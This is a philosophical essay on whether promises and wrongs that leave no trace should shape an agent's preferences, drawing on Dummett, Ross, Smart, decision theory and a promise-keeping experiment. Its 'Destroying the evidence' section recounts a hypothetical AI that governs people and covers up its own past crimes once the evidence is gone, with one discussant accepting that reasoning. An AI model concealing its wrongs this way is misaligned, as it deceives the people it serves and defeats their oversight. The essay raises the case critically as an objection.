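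The victim might still want to die believing that the others are safe. A different offer tests whether that belief is all the victim wants. The killer will now murder the million in any case, but in return for a slap he will tell a completely convincing lie that he won't. A victim who wanted only the comforting belief would accept this offer as readily as the offer to spare the others, but one who cared about the others would refuse it.

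A million murders would leave plenty of traces, but only after the death of the person deciding whether to accept the slap. Accepting it to save the others is therefore evidence against the view that people care only about their own memories and beliefs, but not against the view that they care only about traces somewhere in the world. The sealed cave is a better test of the second view, because an agent that minds the animals' deaths will give something up to avoid the risk of a leak even though nobody will ever find out, while an agent that cares only about traces someone could find will give up nothing.

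At the time of that choice, the deaths are still in the future. So one could hold that an event matters until it happens, and that afterwards only its traces matter. In the cave case, the deaths would then be a fixed loss, and the agent could stop counting them without changing any later choice.

A promise is different, because the agent's later choice decides whether it is kept. Suppose that the pill is free and that paying Ben brings a bonus of 0.1. Before the friend says the name, keeping the promise still lies wholly in the future, so the agent values it at 1. The plan of paying whoever the friend names is then worth

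$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1.1 = 1.03 .$$

But the agent can foresee that after the friend's death it will care only about traces. It will pay Ben whichever name it heard, collect the bonus and take the pill. Judged in advance, that is worth only $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 = 0.40$. The agent would therefore accept a loss of up to 0.63 to commit itself to keeping the promise. For its preferences to be consistent over time, it must still care about the promise once the promise is in the past.

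### Destroying the evidence

An agent that values only traces also has a motive to destroy them. Suppose an agent would gain 3 units of value from committing a wrong, lose 5 if it were discovered, and lose 1 by destroying the evidence. If the agent gives no weight to the wrong itself, it gains 2 by committing the wrong and destroying the evidence. If it also counts the wrong itself as a loss of 5, it loses 2 by committing it even if no one finds out, and 3 if it destroys the evidence as well.

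This problem came up in an online discussion of "normative reductionism", the idea that the value of a world history is the sum of the values of its parts. One participant objected that this view can't account for a preference for having true beliefs about the past. If an artificial intelligence that governed people modelled their preferences this way, it might cover up its own past crimes, reasoning that the crimes could do no more harm once the evidence was gone. Another participant accepted the conclusion, seeing nothing that could further lower anyone's utility if no evidence or detectable difference in the world remained.

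This is a good objection to valuing only traces, but it doesn't apply to every view that adds up the values of parts. A theory can count a wrong as a part of history and give it a negative value that stays in the total whether or not anyone discovers it. Such a theory still gives an agent some reason to hide what it did if discovery would cause distress. If the distress would lower the total by 2 and hiding the wrong would lower it by 1, hiding it leaves the total 1 higher than discovery would. Caring about past wrongs removes the motive to commit a wrong that one can hide, but it doesn't guarantee honesty about wrongs already committed.

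An agent that values only traces could add a rule against destroying evidence, but if breaking the rule matters only when it leaves a trace, the agent can destroy the evidence of the destruction too. The rule works if the agent counts each act of destruction as a loss when it happens, and an additive Markov reward can express this. But then the agent cares about something it did even if no trace of it remains.

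### The name in the agent's own behaviour

A better argument for the importance of traces is that a promise-keeping agent pays Ann if the name was "Ann" and Ben if it was "Ben". The name therefore makes an observable difference to what happens, which seems to contradict the claim that the event is inert.

A distinction that Baltieri and colleagues draw resolves this. Besides the environment channel, which takes actions as free inputs, and the joint process, in which a particular agent produces them, they define an agent channel, which takes observations as inputs and predicts actions. Each of the three has its own smallest set of predictive states. For the joint process, two histories belong together when

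$$P(\text{future actions and observations} \mid h) = P(\text{future actions and observations} \mid h').$$

These groupings need not match. Baltieri and colleagues give the example of an environment with one hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, the other leaves it as it is, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading of it. If a tenth of the readings are wrong, each reading multiplies the odds in favour of the value it shows by 9. If the agent keeps leaving the bit alone, readings that agree push the odds to 9, 81, 729 and higher without limit. The environment channel allows for this, so it has infinitely many states. They then connect the environment to a controller that never leaves the bit alone more than twice before resetting it. Evidence can't build up beyond three readings, and the joint process has only five states.

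There the joint process drops parts of the past that the environment channel has to keep. The reverse happens with Ann and Ben. The table shows whether the name improves each kind of prediction after the friend's death.

| Prediction | Agent that keeps its promise | Agent that always pays Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, given the actions | no | no |
| Actions, given the observations | yes | no |
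| Actions and observations together | yes | no |

The 0.88 bits that didn't help predict the environment are exactly what an observer needs to predict the promise-keeper's payment. So the event is inert for the environment channel but not for the joint process. Both can be true because the environment's response to a given payment doesn't depend on which name came before it.

By keeping its promise, the agent also leaves a trace that other people can read. Suppose someone knows that the friend chose Ann with probability 0.7 and that the agent keeps 90 percent of its promises. If they find the money in Ann's account, the probability that the friend said "Ann" rises to

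$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 0.95 .$$

This supports part of the traces view. The name can now affect the world only through the agent's present memory, and an observer could in principle describe the agent's loyalty to its friend as a present disposition to pay one person instead of the other.

But a difference in the joint process is a poor measure of whether the agent cares, for the same reasons as a difference in choices. If the bonus for paying Ben is large enough, a promise-keeper will pay him whatever the name was, so the name doesn't help predict the payment. Yet the name perfectly predicts whom an indifferent agent will pay if that agent copies the last name it heard. The agent that came late never heard the name, so none of the three models can contain it.

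The states of the joint process are the wrong states for classifying preferences, because whether a preference counted as Markov would depend on whether the agent acted on it. An agent deciding whether to keep its promise has to compare paying Ann with paying Ben after the same history, but the joint process describes only what the agent will in fact do. Promise-keeping would be Markov for an agent that keeps its promises, because the joint state after "Ann" differs from the joint state after "Ben". But if the agent always gave in to temptation and paid Ben, the two histories would share a joint state, and no reward on joint states could express its wish that it had done better.

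A similar problem affects a restricted model that Baltieri and colleagues define, which is intermediate between the environment channel and the joint process. It predicts observations only for actions that the agent has some chance of taking, and returns a failure symbol for any other. They prove that histories with the same joint state also have the same state in the restricted model. If the promise-keeper is perfectly reliable, the restricted model retains the name, because paying Ben returns the failure symbol after "Ann" but not after "Ben". If the agent has even a tiny chance of paying the wrong person, both payments are possible after either name. The restricted model then no longer retains the name, as long as the name affects nothing else the agent might do, but the joint process still does.

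The defender of objectivity therefore has to specify the environment channel, because the joint process also has a unique set of smallest states, and that set classifies the promise differently. There is good reason to choose the environment channel, because a preference ranks plans, including plans the agent will never carry out, and no other model here specifies what would follow from all of them.

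### Whether there are facts without traces

The more radical view does not affect the promise while the agent remembers the name, because a memory is a trace. It applies when the agent forgets or dies, and when the friend said the name to an empty room and nobody now alive has ever known it. The agent that came late to that room pays Ann because there is a 0.7 probability that she is the right person, but if no fact remains about which name the friend said, there is no right person.

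The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed a logic in which some statements are neither true nor false. He did so to defend human freedom (Simons 2014, *Łukasiewicz and the Several Senses of Possibility*). In his 1922 inaugural lecture as Rector of the University of Warsaw, published posthumously in 1961 as "On Determinism", he argued that if a prediction of someone's action is already true, the action has to happen. To leave the person free, he gave the prediction a third value, "possible", written ½.

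His motive doesn't apply to the past, since nobody is now free to decide what the friend said. To extend the idea, one has to assume that a statement about any time is true now only if something that exists now settles it. Once every trace has gone, "The friend said Ann" and "The friend said Ben" then both get the value ½.

The three-valued logic handles this case badly. An implication from $p$ to $q$ has the value 1 if $p \le q$ and $1 - p + q$ otherwise. The usual definition of "$p$ or $q$" is "if $p$ implies $q$, then $q$". When $p$ and $q$ both have the value ½, "$p$ implies $q$" has the value 1, so "$p$ or $q$" has the value $1 - 1 + ½ = ½$. "The friend said Ann or Ben" therefore also counts as only possible, even though the agent that came late has good evidence for it.

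The idea of a branching set of statements, which Woleński uses in *Is the Past Determined (Necessary)?* (2018), describes the situation more accurately. A set branches at a statement if one could add either the statement or its denial without contradiction, and a set branches somewhere if and only if it is incomplete. Woleński applies this to the future, which is open if a complete account of it doesn't follow from the past. If we apply it to the past, a list of every trace anyone could find branches at "The friend said Ann". The list contains evidence that the friend said one of the two names, but it doesn't settle which. This leaves open whether there is a fact about which name the friend said, because some true statements may not be on the list.

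Woleński denies that the past is necessary. King Casimir III of Poland, for example, could have had a son to succeed him. But Woleński holds that whatever actually happened is irreversible. In the same way, the friend could have drawn the other lot, but it can still be a settled fact which lot he drew.

### Dummett and the vanishing past

In his 1969 article "The Reality of the Past", the British philosopher of language Michael Dummett made the most careful attempt to work out the view that past events need present traces. According to Butterfield's *On Time chez Dummett* (2012), Dummett explored the idea hoping to find grounds for rejecting it.

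*A guide to reading “The Reality of the Past”*, a teaching guide to the article, sets out the argument for this view, which starts from what it takes to understand a statement. People show that they understand a statement by agreeing when the evidence supports it, disagreeing when the evidence counts against it, and saying that they don't know when there is none. This practice doesn't seem to require grasping truths that go beyond all possible evidence. If we don't grasp such truths, we have no clear idea of what it would be for the friend to have said "Ann" without leaving any sign of it.

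A realist about the past answers that we understand how a past event can be real without leaving a trace because we understand how statements made at different times are connected. If "Dummett is in his room" is true in 1969, then "Dummett was in his room last year" must be true in 1970. Dummett called these connections truth-value links. A link guarantees that the later statement is true, but not that any evidence for it survives. If a bomb fell on Oxford in December 1969 and destroyed every sign of where Dummett had been, the 1970 statement would still be true.

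Dummett considers two ways of resisting this argument. A global anti-realist, who applies the argument about understanding to everything, denies that we can make sense of an event that left no evidence. Anyone who correctly says that all the evidence of an event has gone must have some evidence that it existed, and that is itself a trace. An anti-realist about the past alone allows that a traceless event may have happened, but not that one certainly did. The guide illustrates this with the two princes who died in the Tower of London. Suppose that either Richard III or Henry, Earl of Richmond, killed them, and that no evidence now shows which. The princes died in every possible history that fits the evidence, so they certainly died. Richard killed them in some of these histories and Henry in others. On this view, only what holds in every such history is really true, so it is neither really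 true that Richard killed them nor really true that he didn't.

This treatment avoids the trouble with the three-valued logic, because the friend says either "Ann" or "Ben" in every possible history. The agent could also keep its odds by giving the histories in which the friend says "Ann" a total weight of 0.7. But whichever person the agent pays, it will never be true that it paid the right one.

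On the traces-only view, events that left no traces would be gone "not merely from our knowledge, but from reality itself", which Dummett found repugnant (quoted in Moretti, *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past*). If an agent destroyed all the evidence of a wrong and nobody remembered it, it would no longer be true that the agent had committed it. The guide refers its readers to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the ruling Party destroys records that contradict it. On this view, the Party would be right about the past if it also got rid of the memories.

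Dummett later tried to avoid this result in *Truth and the Past* (2004) and a 2005 article. One of his reasons came from a puzzle about the bridges of Königsberg. Euler proved that nobody could cross all of them without crossing at least one twice. Suppose an observer stands at each bridge, leaves as soon as a walker has crossed it, and later reports the crossing but not when it happened. Together the reports establish that the walker crossed every bridge, so he must have crossed some bridge twice. But nobody saw a second crossing, and it's now too late to look. If a statement were true only when we had the means to check it now, a valid proof could lead from a truth to something that isn't true. Dummett therefore allowed that a statement is true if someone could have verified it at the time. For a statement about something observable, this means that an observer in the right place at the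 right time would have observed it.

Moretti argues that the past still vanishes. Suppose I come home to find my parrot dead, with feathers all over the room and in the cat's claws. This is good evidence that an observer would have seen the cat kill the parrot, so it is true that the cat did it. Then I clean up, and in time everyone forgets. For Dummett, a claim about what an observer would have seen is true only if there is a ground for it, and the ground is now gone. He can't reply that the observer would have seen one thing or the other, because he regards that as a realist assumption. The same problem arises for the name spoken in the empty room. An observer would have heard a name, but there is no ground for saying that it would have been "Ann". It wouldn't help much if someone had been there, because the claim that someone was there is also about the past, and the evidence for it can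 disappear too.

Realists deny that the past depends on evidence. Butterfield compares distance in time with distance in space. On this view, Abraham Lincoln is far from us in time but as real as Bill Clinton, just as Venus is far from us in space but as real as Earth. As Bourne (2006) puts it in *A Theory of Presentism*, for a realist, a real event located earlier than now makes it true that Socrates taught Plato. Presentists, who hold that only the present exists, need something else to make such statements true, but they don't have to accept that only traces somebody could use as evidence can do so.

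The traces-only view also fits badly with decisions made in advance. The agent outside the cave can think, "If the leak happens, the animals will die and nobody will ever know." This thought makes sense only if the deaths can be real when they happen and later leave no trace anyone can find. Someone who is an anti-realist only about the past can accept this, because he is a realist about the present. He then has a reason to prevent the leak, but he must also say that once the traces are gone, it will no longer be true that the leak killed the animals. This gives the agent no reason to act differently beforehand.

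### Whether any event leaves no trace

The argument about traceless events might not apply to anything if physics guarantees that every event leaves a trace. The laws of nature are reversible if two different states of the world can never develop into the same later state. Under such laws, the complete state of the world at any later time determines what came before. The equations of classical mechanics and the equation for an isolated quantum system are reversible in this sense, but some theories of quantum measurement add random jumps that are not.

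If the laws are reversible, the world in which the friend said "Ann" must differ forever from the world in which he said "Ben". But this doesn't mean that anyone could detect the difference. Let $x$ be 0 if he said "Ann" and 1 if he said "Ben", and let $r$ be a bit that describes the air in the room and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose that a law turns these two bits into two new ones:

$$(x, r) \mapsto (a, b) = (r,\; x \oplus r),$$

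where $x \oplus r$ is 0 if $x$ and $r$ are the same and 1 if they differ. The law is reversible because $x = a \oplus b$, so the two new bits together reveal the name. Separately they reveal nothing. Whichever name the friend said, $a$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is $b$. An agent that can examine only one of them will still give "Ann" a probability of 0.7.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale. A reversible law can spread the name over a million bits so that all of them together determine it, but any 999,999 of them carry no information about it. The event is then inert for an agent that can never bring all the bits together, even though no information has been lost. An event can therefore leave traces and still be inert, as long as those traces make no difference to anything the agent could observe.

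The philosopher David Lewis made the stronger claim that the present overdetermines the past, meaning that many separate parts of the present would each be enough, given the laws, to establish that a past event happened. Reversible laws don't guarantee this. In the two-bit example, only the whole present state determines the name. If Lewis's claim were true of every event, the friend's word would have left many independent traces, and someone would need to find only one of them. Inert events would then be rarer, but they could still occur, because a part of the present can determine the past even if it is too large or too finely detailed for anyone to examine, and the agent's predictions depend on what it can examine.

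Reversible laws would not help Dummett's anti-realist much either, because the argument about understanding concerned evidence that people can respond to, and nobody can respond to the exact positions of a million particles. Presentists could make better use of such laws. They could say that the complete present state of the world, together with the laws, makes it true that Socrates taught Plato, whether or not anyone could ever work it out.

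Reversible laws also give the deflationary view of preferences a victory of a kind. If the complete present state $s$ determines the whole world history $w(s)$, then any utility $U$ over world histories is also a utility over present states:

$$u(s) = U(w(s)).$$

In that sense, a utility over the present state of the world can express every preference about the past, including a preference for having earned one's $100. But this is the physical counterpart of counting the complete history as the state. In the example with two bits, $u$ would have to treat $a = 0, b = 0$ differently from $a = 0, b = 1$ only because the friend said "Ann" in one case and "Ben" in the other. An agent with this utility wouldn't care about the bits for their own sake. Since it couldn't read both bits, it would still have to remember the name to know whom to pay.

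## The view that promises and wrongs matter without traces

An agent that remembers which name its friend said can keep its promise, but it still needs a reason to keep it. Ignoring inert events wouldn't make the agent's predictions worse, and might let it do more good with the money. Philosophers have tried to show that an agent that ignores these events misses something of value, by looking for cases where keeping a promise seems right even though no future benefit favours it.

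### Promises to the dying

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argued against the theory that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. He observed that people who keep a promise out of duty usually think much more about the past than about the future. Ross thought that if keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A and breaking it would produce 1,001 for B, the one extra unit could not justify breaking it. A much larger difference could, because a promise creates only what he called a prima facie duty, which a stronger duty can override.

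Utilitarians, who judge acts by the good they produce, could reply that Ross has left out people's trust in promises. If keeping the promise adds 30 units by strengthening that trust and breaking it removes 20, the totals are 1,030 for keeping it and 981 for breaking it, so the utilitarian agrees with Ross. But a single unit could still decide the matter. If breaking the promise produced 1,051 units for B, the totals would be 1,030 and 1,031, and the utilitarian would favor breaking it. Ross also considers a case in which trust is not at stake. He imagines two men dying together alone, and asks whether one would lose his duty to keep a promise to the other because neither keeping nor breaking it could affect anyone's confidence in promises.

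A later lecture by Ross, *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, contains a case very similar to that of Ann and Ben. A dying man, A, entrusts his property to B, who promises to hand it over to C. C knows nothing about this, so he can't be disappointed. B believes the dead know nothing, and nobody else heard the promise. A utilitarian would tell B to give the property to whoever can make the best use of it, even if that is B himself. Ross thought honest people would regard this as an outrageous breach of trust. He defended the artificial set-up as the best way to isolate the point in dispute.

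A fixed penalty on the act can't express B's duty, because the predictive state doesn't contain the promise. If A had left the property to B's judgement instead, B's forecasts would be the same but his duty would be different. Ross suggests thinking of a promised benefit as $n$ times as binding as the same benefit without a promise, where $n$ is greater than 1 and is larger for a more explicit promise. Suppose C would gain 10 from the property, D would gain 15, and $n$ is 2. C's claim then counts for 20 with the promise, which outweighs D's 15, but only 10 without it. The promise can change the order of the futures because it multiplies the value of only one, whereas platinum in the mining example multiplied the value of every future by the same number. B therefore needs a history-dependent ranking.

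Ross also separates a promise from the expectations it creates. Suppose a foreigner misunderstands an idiom and believes I have promised to do something for him. If I don't do it, he will be as disappointed as if I had promised. Ross thinks I might do it out of kindness, but I wouldn't have the duty that a promise creates. If the foreigner's belief is the same either way and nobody else was listening, only my memory of what I said separates the two cases. Drawing this distinction therefore also requires a history-dependent ranking.

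### The jockey club and the hospital

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, accepts the kind of conclusion that Ross finds outrageous. Smart imagines promising a friend who is dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he could give the money to a hospital that would do more good with it. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it wouldn't weaken anyone's faith in promises. Smart concludes that he ought to give the money to the hospital, although he is fairly sure that in practice he would keep his word. He adds that if a note in a bottle later revealed the promise, people should condemn him, because condemning an act can be useful even if the act was right.

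Smart does accept that breaking the promise would slightly weaken his habit of keeping promises, and that he would feel uncomfortable whenever somebody asked what his friend had wanted, because he would have to lie. If his own feelings are among the things he can observe, the promise still helps predict something observable. But a utilitarian who could easily get rid of the discomfort would have no reason to keep it. Ross argues that we fear what such an act would do to our character only because we already find the act detestable. For a utilitarian, keeping the promise when breaking it would do more good should damage one's character more than breaking it.

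Smart compares moral rules to a nautical almanac that gives the right position 99 percent of the time. It would be absurd for a sailor who had calculated the ship's exact position to follow the almanac when the two disagreed. This comparison assumes a promise is only a guide to which act will do the most good. If Ross is right, a promise is a separate reason for acting, and calculating the consequences doesn't make it redundant.

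Ross and Smart disagree about whether our reactions to these cases are evidence. Ross treats the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, and would reject one only if it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. Smart thinks that common morality is partly superstition and confusion. A utilitarian can explain why a promise to a dead man feels binding. People learn to keep promises in ordinary life, where breaking them does damage, and the feeling persists when the damage is absent. This weakens Ross's evidence, because people would have the feeling whether or not the promise was binding. But Smart bases his own theory on feelings of benevolence, which might be explained in a similar way. His argument shows that an agent can consistently ignore promises that leave no trace, but it doesn't show that honouring them is a mistake.

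### Wrongs that need only a cost

Many other condemnations of unseen wrongs don't require the past to change anyone's ranking. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's case of a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely, but who never suffers as a result. Nagel uses the case against the idea that what you don't know can't hurt you, which implies that the man has had no misfortune.

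An agent that agrees with Nagel needs only a penalty on the act to decide whether to join in the ridicule. The man trusts the agent as a friend, and the predictive state includes this trust because it affects how he will behave. The agent can count a loss of 5 when it ridicules him. As with the old lie, it can then forget the loss, unless it thinks it owes him amends.

Smart's example of a gardener works the same way. During a drought, the gardener secretly waters some flowers despite a ban and gives them anonymously to a home for old ladies. If this is unfair to everyone who obeys the ban, the unfairness depends on the ban and the drought, which are present facts. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, considers someone who wants rhinos to survive. If satisfying people's preferences is good in itself, killing the last rhinos is bad even if this person never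 hears of it. As with the leak in the cave, an agent can count the expected harm against any act that might cause it.

In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Heathwood also quotes, Parfit meets a stranger with a disease that people believe is fatal, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowledge. If a person's life goes better whenever one of their desires is fulfilled, Parfit's life has gone better. He found this implausible and suggested counting only desires about one's own life. But an agent can care about the stranger without caring about its own desires, and this doesn't need a history-dependent ranking either. The agent can count the chance of a cure as a benefit of donating, as long as the predictive state determines that chance.

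Ross's list of duties divides in a similar way. The duties not to injure others, to benefit them and to improve oneself concern what an act does or what will follow from it. The duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude depend on what somebody did earlier. The duty of justice can also depend on this, because Ross describes it as distributing happiness according to merit. When the earlier act has left no trace, an agent can fulfil these duties reliably only if it remembers the act.

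Sometimes even the description of a present act depends on the past. Heathwood's list of possible wrongs to the dead includes defaming them and ignoring their wills. A will in a lawyer's safe is part of the predictive state, so a penalty for ignoring it is enough. But suppose only the agent saw how a soldier died. Whether it is slander to say that he ran away depends on whether he did, and a penalty based only on the predictive state and the agent's words would be the same either way.

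### Harm that nobody feels

The experience requirement is the principle that nothing benefits or harms people unless it changes what they experience. Heathwood quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who asks how something could benefit a person if it never "touches" her. If the requirement is true, Nagel's man has suffered no misfortune, and the dying friend loses nothing when the agent pays the wrong person.

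Critics of the experience requirement often appeal to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Many people judge that they would be better off living a real life, even if it felt the same. Defenders can reject that judgement, and some argue that if nothing can harm the dead, that is a reason to accept the requirement.

Even if the requirement is true, it gives little support to an agent that ignores inert events. It excludes harms that don't affect the victim's experience, whereas an event is inert if it makes no difference to what the agent can later observe. If the leak in the sealed cave makes the animals suffer, it is bad for them under the requirement, even though nobody will ever know. Conversely, a man may never feel a betrayal that his friends recorded in letters anyone could find.

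The requirement also concerns only what is good or bad for someone. Ross doesn't claim that B harms the dead man by keeping his property. Heathwood points out that we might wrong the dead without harming them, by violating their rights or breaking a promise to them. He notes that Partridge, for one, thinks the dead can be wronged but not harmed.

Philosophers who do believe in posthumous harm usually explain it by frustrated desires. In Heathwood's example, Zed wants cremation, but the people who deal with his remains bury him. An obvious objection is that by then there is no Zed to harm. The standard reply is that the burial makes his life worse at the time when he still had the desire. The burial need not cause anything in the past to do this. If Mia announces that today's cigarette is her last but smokes another in five years, the later cigarette makes it false that today's was her last,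 without causing anything to happen today. In the same way, paying Ben could make it true that the friend had a wish that would never be fulfilled.

It is harder to explain why a wish should count when nobody has it any more. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old boy who wanted to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to at fifty, skipping the ride seems harmless. But the dead no longer have their wishes either. One reply is that the boy wanted the ride only if he would still want it at the time, while people who make requests about their remains don't attach this condition. Heathwood objects that the boy might have insisted on the ride whatever he later wanted, and skipping it would still seem harmless.

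Rønnow-Rasmussen finds a similar problem for moral theories that give past wishes the same weight as present ones. In one example, Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling, but now mildly favors it. If only the strength of a wish counts, her old wish outweighs her present one and Tom should keep the house, which is hard to accept.

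An explanation based on the friend's wish therefore has to account for why the wish still matters after the friend dies but not after the friend changes their mind. If it can, the agent needs a history-dependent ranking whenever the agent alone knows what the friend wanted, because the wish determines whether Ann or Ben should get the money.

Basing the duty on the promise avoids this problem but raises the question of who, if anyone, is owed the duty. Ott argues in *Are There Duties To The Dead?* that we have no duties to the dead because no one exists to whom we could owe them. *Directed Obligations and the Trouble with Deathbed Promises* argues more narrowly that some popular accounts, on which breaking a promise wrongs the person who received it, can't in their current forms explain a duty to keep deathbed promises. Albrecht (2018), in *Graveside and Other Asymmetrical Promises*, argues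 that a promise can bind someone directly to a person who cannot acknowledge it. Taylor holds that breaking a promise to someone who has since died can't wrong the dead person but could wrong the living. This would help with the promise to Ann or Ben only if the agent could wrong a living person who never learns of it, most obviously whichever of them should have had the money. Ross faces Ott's question too, because he describes making a promise as entering a new relation to one particular person.

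### Choosing by what is still possible

Someone could agree that breaking a promise is bad and still think it irrational to let the past change how they rank their options. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond based a theory of choice over time on a requirement of this kind, that a person's choices at any point should depend only on the consequences that are still possible. He called this requirement consequentialism, although it is a condition on choices and not the moral theory of the same name.

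The economist Mark Machina published a well-known challenge in 1989. A mother has one treat, which she can give to her daughter or her son. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose, because a toss is fair. The daughter wins. The son points out that his mother preferred tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance.

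If an outcome includes only which child has the treat, expected utility can't explain why she wanted to toss the coin, since a lottery between two equally good outcomes can't be better than both. But suppose her preferences depend on the daughter's chance $p$ of getting the treat in this way:

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p).$$

Tossing the coin scores $V(0.5) = 1$, while giving the treat directly to either child scores 0. Suppose the daughter wins the toss. A mother who applied the same formula only to what was still possible would score handing over the treat at 0 and tossing again at 1. She would reason the same way after every toss, so neither child would ever get the treat. If she keeps judging whole plans from the beginning, she stops after one toss, because tossing once and accepting the result scores 1. Tossing again only if the daughter wins the first toss would give the daughter a 0.25 chance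 of the treat and score 0.75.

Machina concluded that people with preferences like these should continue to take account of risks they have already faced. Others prefer to include the toss in the description of the outcome, so that the daughter having the treat after winning the toss is better than her having it after losing. If the treat is worth 1 when it goes to the winner of the first toss and 0 otherwise, the mother maximizes ordinary expected utility by tossing once and stopping.

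The two sides describe the mother differently, but they agree that she needs to remember how the coin landed. Suppose she tosses it while the children are asleep and then puts it back in her pocket. Nothing she can observe later depends on the result, but she wants to give the treat to her daughter after one result and to her son after the other. On either description, her ranking is history-dependent, as it is for an agent that has promised to pay Ann or Ben.

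Whether the mother violates Hammond's requirement depends on what counts as a consequence. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, reports that Hammond wanted consequences to include everything the person might care about. In the promise case, the consequence would then include who was promised the money. After promising Ann, the agent can bring about "Ann has the money, as promised", but after promising Ben it can't, so Hammond's requirement allows it to choose differently in the two cases. If consequences include only who has the money, the same consequences are available after either promise, and an agent that keeps its promise violates the requirement.

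Game theorists usually define consequences more broadly, Perea explains, as the full sequence of moves in a game, which would include the friend's words. He argues that even this may be too narrow. Suppose you are about to walk out of an argument with your friend Barbara, and you want to slam the door only if she would have shouted at you had you stayed. Your preference then depends on something that never happens, so Perea expands the consequences to include what Barbara would have done.

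Hammond's requirement therefore gives no reason to ignore inert events unless one assumes that consequences exclude them, and the two sides dispute that assumption. Broome's rule about which outcomes to distinguish is one way to settle the dispute, but it requires judging whether the promise or the toss is worth caring about.

### Sunk costs and redeeming the past

A more practical objection is that people who act for the sake of the past commit the sunk-cost fallacy, letting a cost they can't recover influence what they do next. Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* gives the example of a person who paid \$120 for a concert ticket that nobody else wants. On the day of the concert, someone gives her a ticket to another one she would much rather see. Suppose the better concert is worth 10 to her and the other 7. If she counts wasting a ticket she paid for as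 a loss of 5, going to the better concert is worth only 5 to her, so she goes to the worse one. If the first ticket had been free, she would have gone to the better concert.

Standard decision theory permits this, because it allows any coherent preferences. Kauppinen still thinks she is irrational, since using the ticket does her no good. But he denies that all concern for the past is irrational. He proposes that a past investment is a sunk cost only if nothing the person can do now or later will make a noteworthy difference to its value for them.

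A sunk cost in this sense adds the same amount to every plan, as the old lie did when the agent counted it as a fixed loss, so it cannot change which plan is best. A promise is different because whether the agent keeps it depends on whether the agent pays. Treating the promise as a sunk cost would assume that keeping it makes no difference, which Smart believes and Ross denies.

Kauppinen applies his proposal to self-interest. He credits the philosopher Thomas Kelly, among others, with the idea that although we can't change what happened, we can change its significance. (Kelly also points out that going to the worse concert to avoid feeling bad about the ticket is not honouring a sunk cost, because it is a choice about future feelings.) In one of Kauppinen's examples, Jerry, a lawyer who recovered from addiction, has two job offers, one helping young people, many of whom have problems with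 drugs or alcohol, and the other helping immigrants. He would be equally happy and successful in either. Kauppinen thinks Jerry has a reason to choose the first, because using what he learned from his addiction would partly redeem those years.

This shows that a person may care about the past for its own sake, but the past in this case isn't inert. Jerry's addiction gave him an insight into other addicts, which helps predict how well he will do the job. The past would be inert if he could have gained exactly the same insight from several happy years as a volunteer in a clinic, and every other trace of the difference had gone. Only the history with the addiction would contain bad years to redeem. If redeeming them is worth 1 to Jerry and the job with immigrants comes with a bonus worth 0.5, he should take the job with addicts after the addiction and the job with immigrants after the years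 in the clinic, so he needs a history-dependent ranking.

Even if Jerry can make his past better, he may wonder why he should. The philosopher Dale Dorsey answers that anyone who starts a project expects their future self to help finish it, so refusing their past self the same help would be inconsistent. Kauppinen replies that this treats one person at different times as several people, and that if they were separate, the present self would not owe it to itself to help the past one. If Jerry is the same person throughout, his past is part of his own life, and he needs no special argument for caring how it goes.

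Kauppinen also holds that greater effort and skill make success more valuable to a person, and failure worse. This makes the sunk cost fallacy hard to recognize from behaviour alone. Suppose finishing a project is worth 5 to a researcher, and switching to another is worth 8. Suppose finishing would also redeem the work she has already done, which adds 1 after one year and 4 after nine. She should then switch after one year, when finishing is worth 6 in total, but carry on after nine, when it is worth 9. A researcher who just can't bear to abandon an investment would make the same choices. To call one of them rational and the other not, we would have to decide whether finishing the project really makes the earlier years more worthwhile.

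## Evidence on whether people act on such events

Experiments can show whether people respond to a past fact when its expected effects stay the same, though choices alone may not show whether acting for the sake of the past is rational. Economists have mostly studied such responses with promises. People cooperate more after promising to, and one of the two main explanations is that they want to keep their word. The other is that they dislike disappointing people, so a promise matters only because it raises someone's expectations. This second explanation requires no concern for the past, because an expectation is a present fact about someone's mind.

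### Switching partners after a promise

To separate the two explanations, Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, ran an experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany. They came in six sessions of 32 and played eight rounds, never meeting the same person twice. Each round had five steps:

1. The computer put the students in pairs, and each sent the other two short messages. Neither knew yet who would make the decision.
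2. The computer made one member of each pair the "dictator", who would decide about the money, and the other the recipient.
3. In half the pairs, the dictator got a new recipient from another pair. Dictators learned about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier messages, which they nearly always did. Recipients never learned whether a switch had happened.
4. The dictator either took €14 and left the recipient nothing, or shared. Sharing left the dictator with €10 and gave the recipient a 5/6 chance of €12.
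5. The recipient guessed what the dictator would do, and the dictator guessed the recipient's guess.

About 79 percent of the students promised to share. Recipients who had received a promise had the same reason to be hopeful whether or not there was a switch, and the dictators knew this. If dictators cared only about recipients' expectations, they should have treated these recipients alike. The guesses in the table range from 0 (the recipient is sure the dictator won't share) to 1 (the recipient is sure the dictator will).

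| Dictator's situation | Dictator's guess about the recipient's expectation | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Promised, same recipient | 0.80 | 73% |
| Promised, new recipient with a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| Promised, new recipient without a promise | 0.62 | 52% |
| Did not promise, same recipient | 0.60 | 52% |

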